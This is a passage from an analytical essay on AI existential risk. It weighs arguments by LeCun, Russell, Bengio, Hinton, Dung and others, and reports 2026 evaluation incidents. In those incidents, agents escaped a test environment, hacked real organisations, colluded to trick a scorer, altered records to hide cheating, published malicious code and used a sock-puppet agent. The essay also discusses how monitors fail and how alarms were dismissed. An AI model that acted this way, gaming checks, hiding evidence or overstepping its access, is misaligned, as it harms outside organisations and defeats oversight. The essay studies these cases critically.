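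Cappelen and colleagues instead list the ways humanity could survive, such as a halt in AI progress or success in giving machines the right aims, and estimate the chance that all of them fail. Dung objected that this estimate is only an upper limit, because any way of surviving they left out would lower the danger. They accepted this in principle but compared the task to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. They argued that if you consider the common reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, your guess won't be far wrong, even though you have left out others. The comparison is a little generous, because we know from experience why friends miss parties, and we have no such experience of living alongside superintelligent machines.

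Carlsmith's figure deliberately leaves out some dangers, such as AI systems that give the wrong people too much power. When he tried low and high estimates for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Because that range is so wide, the list of steps is more useful than the total. Two people who disagree about the danger can compare their numbers for each step and see whether they differ about what machines will want or about whether people could stop them.

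### Agents that broke into other systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had weakened their usual tendency to refuse such work. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and took the answers from its database. According to OpenAI (2026), all the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

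The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' records and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They had found a way to obtain the answers within hours but wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious.

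Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. We wouldn't expect this from agents with a strong will to survive, although the end of a test run may not be much like death for a model whose weights remain in storage. The agents also tried to alter records that would have exposed the cheating, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

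So the agents appear to have been pursuing a high score. OpenAI had asked them to solve hacking problems, and many of them put their effort into making cheating look like a solution, which resembles the reward hacking that training can produce. They weren't doing quite what OpenAI wanted, but nothing in the investigators' summary suggests that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face or anyone else.

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious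 software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' aims.

After a longer investigation, which turned up a fourth incident, Anthropic was more critical of its models. It found that they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and made it clearer that the systems were real, its behavior hardly changed,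 and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The internal model's decision to stop may have been lucky, since it continued the attack in most repeated runs.

These results weaken the reassurance that Thorstad drew from GPT-4o's answer about cancer. Mythos 5 also understood the moral objection and stated it plainly, but found a reason to think it didn't apply.

Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the exercise and couldn't. This is nearly the opposite of a machine that resists being shut down. These findings warrant some caution because investigators rely partly on the reasons that models write down, and Anthropic admitted that in July it had put too much trust in what Claude said it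 believed.

The incidents also happened during hacking exercises. The developers had told the models to break into something and had removed protections that customers' versions have, so the incidents can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary work. Quanta Magazine's essay, published three months before the disclosures, had concluded that we had no reason to fear machines tricking or destroying us to avoid shutdown unless we told them to. The incidents don't contradict this, since no model appears to have attacked anyone to stay on. But the models attacked Hugging Face and the other organisations without being told to, because it seemed useful for the task.

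People were able to stop the agents once they noticed and decided to act. Hugging Face's security team detected the attack and stopped it. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and that the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them. When Anthropic later simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

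## The case for presuming AI harmless, and the objections to it

People noticed the attack on Hugging Face and stopped it, and those who presume AI harmless expect most failures to end that way. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. Hawkins also expects engineers to build safety features into intelligent machines.

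LeCun didn't expect designers to get everything right the first time. He pointed out that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. But he thought machines would be easier to correct than people, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while parents and lawmakers can shape a person's motives only through teaching and punishment. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that the people in charge of a machine could teach it to behave without changing its code.

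Both sides cited Facebook's decision to abandon clicks as an objective. LeCun regarded the change as ordinary maintenance, and said the company had since stopped using time spent in the app as a measure too. Russell emphasized that the designers of a system that reached billions of people for hours every day had chosen the wrong objective in the first place. He thought this kind of mistake was hard to correct from outside. A program that learns from rewards will try to change what people want if that raises its score, and a government would find that change much harder to measure than a factory's smoke, which it can tax.

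LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, but he doubted that people would accidentally build a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective they couldn't change. He said existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it. Bengio worried that people would have less time to react to more capable agents, because such agents find it easier to exploit a gap between the written objective and the intended one, and their mistakes do more damage. Facebook's history suggests that companies do correct bad objectives, but only after some of the damage is done, which may be acceptable for clickbait but less so for more capable agents.

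The comparison with cars is also limited because, as Byrnes pointed out, a car doesn't look for a way round its brakes. If a simple rule can't hold a cleverer machine, the alternative is a barrier with no gaps. Byrnes mentions a plan by Marcus Hutter and colleagues to keep a machine behind several stages of airtight boxes, Faraday cages (which block radio signals) and laser interlocks. He welcomes such plans, but they are very different from automatic braking and from the test environment that OpenAI's models left through an unknown software flaw. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack.

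In 2023 LeCun and Mitchell publicly debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun argued that it doesn't, because people will solve the problem. Byrnes compared this to the claim that fires rarely spread through cities. An outside observer can correctly say this, but a fire chief can't treat it as a reason to relax, because it is true only as long as the fire service does its job. Similarly, the prediction that designers will add good safeguards depends on designers believing they need them.

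### Machines that police other machines

LeCun also had a plan for when safeguards fail. He argued that a machine designed only to neutralise a rogue one would "win every time" if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. When Zador suggested robots that would protect people from other robots, Russell called the solution "frankly terrifying" and said he supposed the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that defensive robots would carry weapons and could have the wrong goals themselves. LeCun replied that he had in mind a police force, not an army, with authority over AI systems and none over people. But somebody would have to build that restriction into the police machines correctly, which poses the same problem as building safeguards into any other AI.

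Policing an AI system is a broad task, unlike chess and the other narrow tasks at which specialised machines tend to win. To recognise that an ordinary-looking purchase or a polite email is a step towards a takeover, the policing machine has to understand most of what the rogue machine understands, which makes it a general system too.

LeCun suggested that equally capable AI systems could also set the objectives of other systems. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces fake pictures and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning, the other network ends up producing a single kind of picture that the discriminator mistakes for real. An AI system that polices others would therefore have to keep learning, and it could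 learn only from offences that somebody had discovered.

How well policing works also depends on what people do after an alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of a machine's attempts to break out. If people switch the machine off at the first alarm, it has a 1% chance of getting out. If they dismiss every alarm as harmless and let the machine continue, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitor raised an alarm during an OpenAI test, but staff let the test continue. Language models may not always be reliable monitors, since in several tests they protected the models they were supposed to oversee.

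### Whether great intelligence brings good values

A more hopeful argument is that a superintelligent machine wouldn't need policing, because it would understand what is right. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for danger depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. The case combines the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim, but in a different sense of the word. In their view, a machine would need general intelligence like ours to escape control, and that includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. They think the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end.

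Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it has to think well beyond the game, realising that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Yet people who fear this machine assume it will never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it shouldn't stab people because stabbing hurts them. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume the machine can have the first kind of thought but not the second. A person playing chess with a small child can see that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

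The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has similarly objected to the assumption that a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would master moral philosophy to deceive people but never use it to question that goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is obvious.

Dung replies that a machine could have all these moral thoughts without being motivated to act on them. The orthogonality thesis concerns what a machine wants, and a machine might write excellent ethics papers without wanting to act on them. If it wants only to win at Go, the thought about the off switch gives it a reason to act, because it would win fewer games if it were switched off. The thought that other things matter more than Go doesn't, and changing its goal would probably also mean winning less. This explains the line that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary, which separates the thoughts that would help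 the machine win from those that wouldn't.

But people do change their deepest goals after thinking about them, and it isn't obvious why a machine couldn't. Dung suggests comparing a machine's final goal to the human need for food and oxygen, which nobody can reason away, and adds that humans and machines may simply differ in this respect. The comparison fits a machine with one goal better than a machine with many. When people give up an ambition, they often do so because it was damaging something else they care about, such as their family. A machine with several goals might revise one for the same reason, so reflection could improve a machine that already cared about some of the right things.

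Some philosophers think that reason rules out certain goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He has made no factual mistake and his preferences are consistent, but they seem irrational. If a superintelligent machine could recognise this, perhaps it would also recognise that counting grains of sand isn't worth its time. The usual objection is that intelligence mainly helps people make their views consistent, and the man's views are consistent already. Someone who starts from strange values could think very hard and end up with a more consistent version of them.

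Dung also considers an argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström. It has three premises: there are objective moral truths, we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is motivated to do it. If all three hold, a superintelligence would know what is right and be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between moral judgment and motivation. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because those who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject the link.

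Dung thinks the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Philosophers who accept the link between moral judgement and motivation already have to account for people who can explain why cruelty is wrong but feel no reluctance to be cruel. They say that such people aren't making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a machine that stated that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, so the link doesn't rule out such a machine.

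The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest claim, which Dung also discusses. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, a machine without moral sensitivity might be possible but hard to build, which would be good news and is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. But his argument more directly supports the claim that AI systems would be able to recognize moral considerations than the claim that they would be motivated to act on them.

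### Machines that understand what people mean

A machine might be safe even without good values of its own if it understood its instructions well enough. Hinton told *The Atlantic* in September 2026 that a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people. According to Ma, he added that a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world.

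Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini developed this idea in 2023 in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. In another, a program trained to find a yellow diagonal line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and usually chose the gem. The researchers had no way to tell it whether colour or shape mattered. An agent built on a language model needs only a sentence in English, and it has learned enough about bricks to distinguish stacking one from flipping it. Its goals, beliefs and plans are also stored as ordinary sentences, which people can read.

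Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used Carlsmith's figures to estimate how much difference this makes. They assumed that highly capable AI would exist, and tried a large and a smaller reduction for each step that language agents affect:

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
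| Humanity permanently loses its power | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The last two totals differ almost fortyfold, mainly because one column divides the first and third steps by ten and the other by two. So the table is better evidence of whether Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the danger rises or falls than of its size.

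They also discuss the worry that the language model inside an agent could have goals of its own. A model asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, for example, might write a plan that secretly served some other purpose. They answer that the model would have no reason to mislead, because nobody tells it that its words are driving an agent. They add that it could carry out a long plan only by writing it into the agent's memory, where people could read it, and that an older, more trusted model could check each plan for danger.

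The first of these answers is out of date. Developers now use rewards to train models specifically to work as agents, so a badly chosen reward can cause trouble even if the user's instruction is clear. The answer about readable plans has held up better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had written down their reasoning, so investigators could reconstruct why they did it, although models sometimes tell users less than they write in private.

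Thorstad thinks that language models' grasp of morality makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. He also thinks that systems, like people, mislearn goals less often as they meet a wider range of situations. Chatbots rarely take requests to absurd lengths in ordinary use, which supports his view. But a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to disguise their cheating, so they apparently knew that it went against the purpose of the test.

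Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of language models on human feedback, described a similar case in November 2026. According to *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026), a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The software's maintainers were an obstacle to the agent. It hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. Knowing that a second voice will make a request look more reasonable takes a good understanding of people, which can help a machine serve them or mislead them.

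Hinton's carbon dioxide example depends on the same distinction. He thinks a more intelligent AI might be safer if its main concern were our well-being, but for now its main concern is whatever goal it has been given. At the event where Christiano spoke, he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Developers can still make use of a model's moral understanding. Training on ethical advice greatly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests, and it is hard to see how that could have worked on a model that didn't understand the advice.

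### Building in concern for people

If understanding isn't enough, designers could try to give machines a drive to look after people. Hinton proposed in 2025 that they build in something like the maternal instinct that gives a baby influence over its mother. LeCun had argued in 2019 for hardwired objectives that include safeguards, and his later machine design includes a hardwired component called the intrinsic cost.

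LeCun and Hinton both want to make AI safe through its own motives, but they disagree about who remains in charge. LeCun expects people to keep control and to correct the objective when something goes wrong, while Hinton's proposal is meant for a time when they can't. The baby in his analogy has no way to make its mother listen, but she doesn't want to ignore it. If Hinton's idea worked, it would still work after machines had become too powerful for anyone to correct, but nobody could then fix even a slight error in it.

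A maternal machine might also not leave people in charge of their own lives. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people in order to get things done. Parents do this to small children. Maternal care is also selective. A mother bear is devoted to her cubs and dangerous to anyone who comes near them, so designers would have to make sure that the machine treated everyone as its child.

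TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that Hinton again called for giving AI maternal instincts at a summit in New York in spring 2026, and that cognitive scientists disputed the proposal. In October he urged developers to build in a lasting concern for people, but questioned whether it could endure in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

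Bostrom's argument that agents tend to protect their goals is a partial answer. A mother offered a pill that would make her stop caring about her child would refuse it, because she cares about the child now. A machine that cared about people would have the same reason to keep its concern for them. It might still damage that concern by mistake while rewriting itself, or trade it away if it cared more about something else. Goal protection helps only if designers get the concern right at the start, because a machine would have the same reason to protect a bad goal.

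### Who has to prove what

Even the 99.9% chance of success that Bengio thought would satisfy LeCun and Zador, but not Russell, leaves a 0.1% chance of failure. If failure meant that everyone died, that would amount to

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths.

None of them offered 99.9% as a measured probability. Bengio argued that two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to accept the risk.

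In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value that US policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year, and removing a 0.1% risk is worth $10,000. He estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the country gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The $100,000 and $10,000 values count only people who are already alive, but they assume that the money would remove the risk completely, and nobody knows how much that would cost.

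Sceptics answer that such arithmetic can justify almost anything. If someone invents a one-in-a-million chance that our radio signals will provoke hostile aliens to wipe us out, multiplying it by 8 billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths, which seems to justify switching off the transmitters. The same method can also support a case against delaying AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, delaying it by one year would mean 15 million more deaths, nearly twice Bengio's 8 million. The results depend on the assumed probabilities, and multiplying them doesn't show whether they are well founded.

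Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued against such fears in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). He wrote that disaster scenarios need a long chain of events, any of which might not happen, and that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate". That record could hardly be different for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to note a correct one, but it does show that a forecaster's confidence is very weak evidence. Like Pinker, Shermer also counted on slow progress to leave time for safeguards.

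Thorstad makes a more careful argument that doesn't depend on past prophecies. He thinks a claim as strong as the one that many kinds of AI would seek power to a catastrophic degree needs a strong argument, especially now that it influences policy. He mentions Britain's 2023 international summit and the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received to work on such dangers. If the argument is weak, the money might be better spent on poverty, global health and climate change.

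Byrnes objects to the idea that we need a tested model before taking the danger seriously. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching, nobody could calculate the chance that the aliens would wipe us out, yet nobody would call it negligible. He thinks advanced AI will have a lot in common with a new intelligent species. Hinton agrees. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Hinton used the title phrase in October 2026. But people train and test AI systems and can read much of their reasoning, none of which is true of aliens.

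The amount of evidence needed also depends on the decision it is meant to justify. Müller and Cannon think the standard argument for existential risk fails, but they admit that they could be wrong and say the danger is worth investigating because so much is at stake. A modest chance of disaster is enough to justify research. Stopping all development would require much more evidence, because people would lose whatever good the technology could do. Releasing a system that nobody could switch off should also require strong evidence that it is safe. Neither harmlessness nor catastrophe should be presumed. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* addresses only the presumption of catastrophe, citing Gallow against the view that it is the "default option".

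### Expert opinion in late 2026

Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and that the next six to 12 months already carried meaningful risks. He argued that developers reward models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Field reports that he and Hinton regard training on human feedback, the method Christiano helped create, as a temporary "band-aid".

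CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at more than 10%. His estimate covers the next ten years. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Hubinger considers today's models low-risk, according to a Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, but he fears a superintelligence produced by AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and he says nobody has yet found a way to align one.

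The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because people could survive a takeover and because Christiano gave no number. Both are personal judgements by people who know the systems well, and outsiders can't check them the way they could check a calculation. People who choose to work on AI safety probably took the danger more seriously than most people to begin with.

Other commentators are less alarmed. The newsletter Interconnects said the extinction debate spread suddenly partly because "fear sells". That helps explain why Coxon's warning spread so widely, but it is not evidence about whether he was right. In October, Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton's record of predictions. Constantin reports that Hinton replied and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

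In 2026, Thorstad remained unconvinced that machines will seek power on a catastrophic scale, and said that no known case of a mislearned goal comes close to the kind that argument depends on. Hubinger might accept much of this about current models, which he also considers low-risk. They differ more about future systems. Hubinger's fear depends on AI systems building ever more capable successors, and Thorstad has separately challenged the argument that this would lead to a superintelligence.
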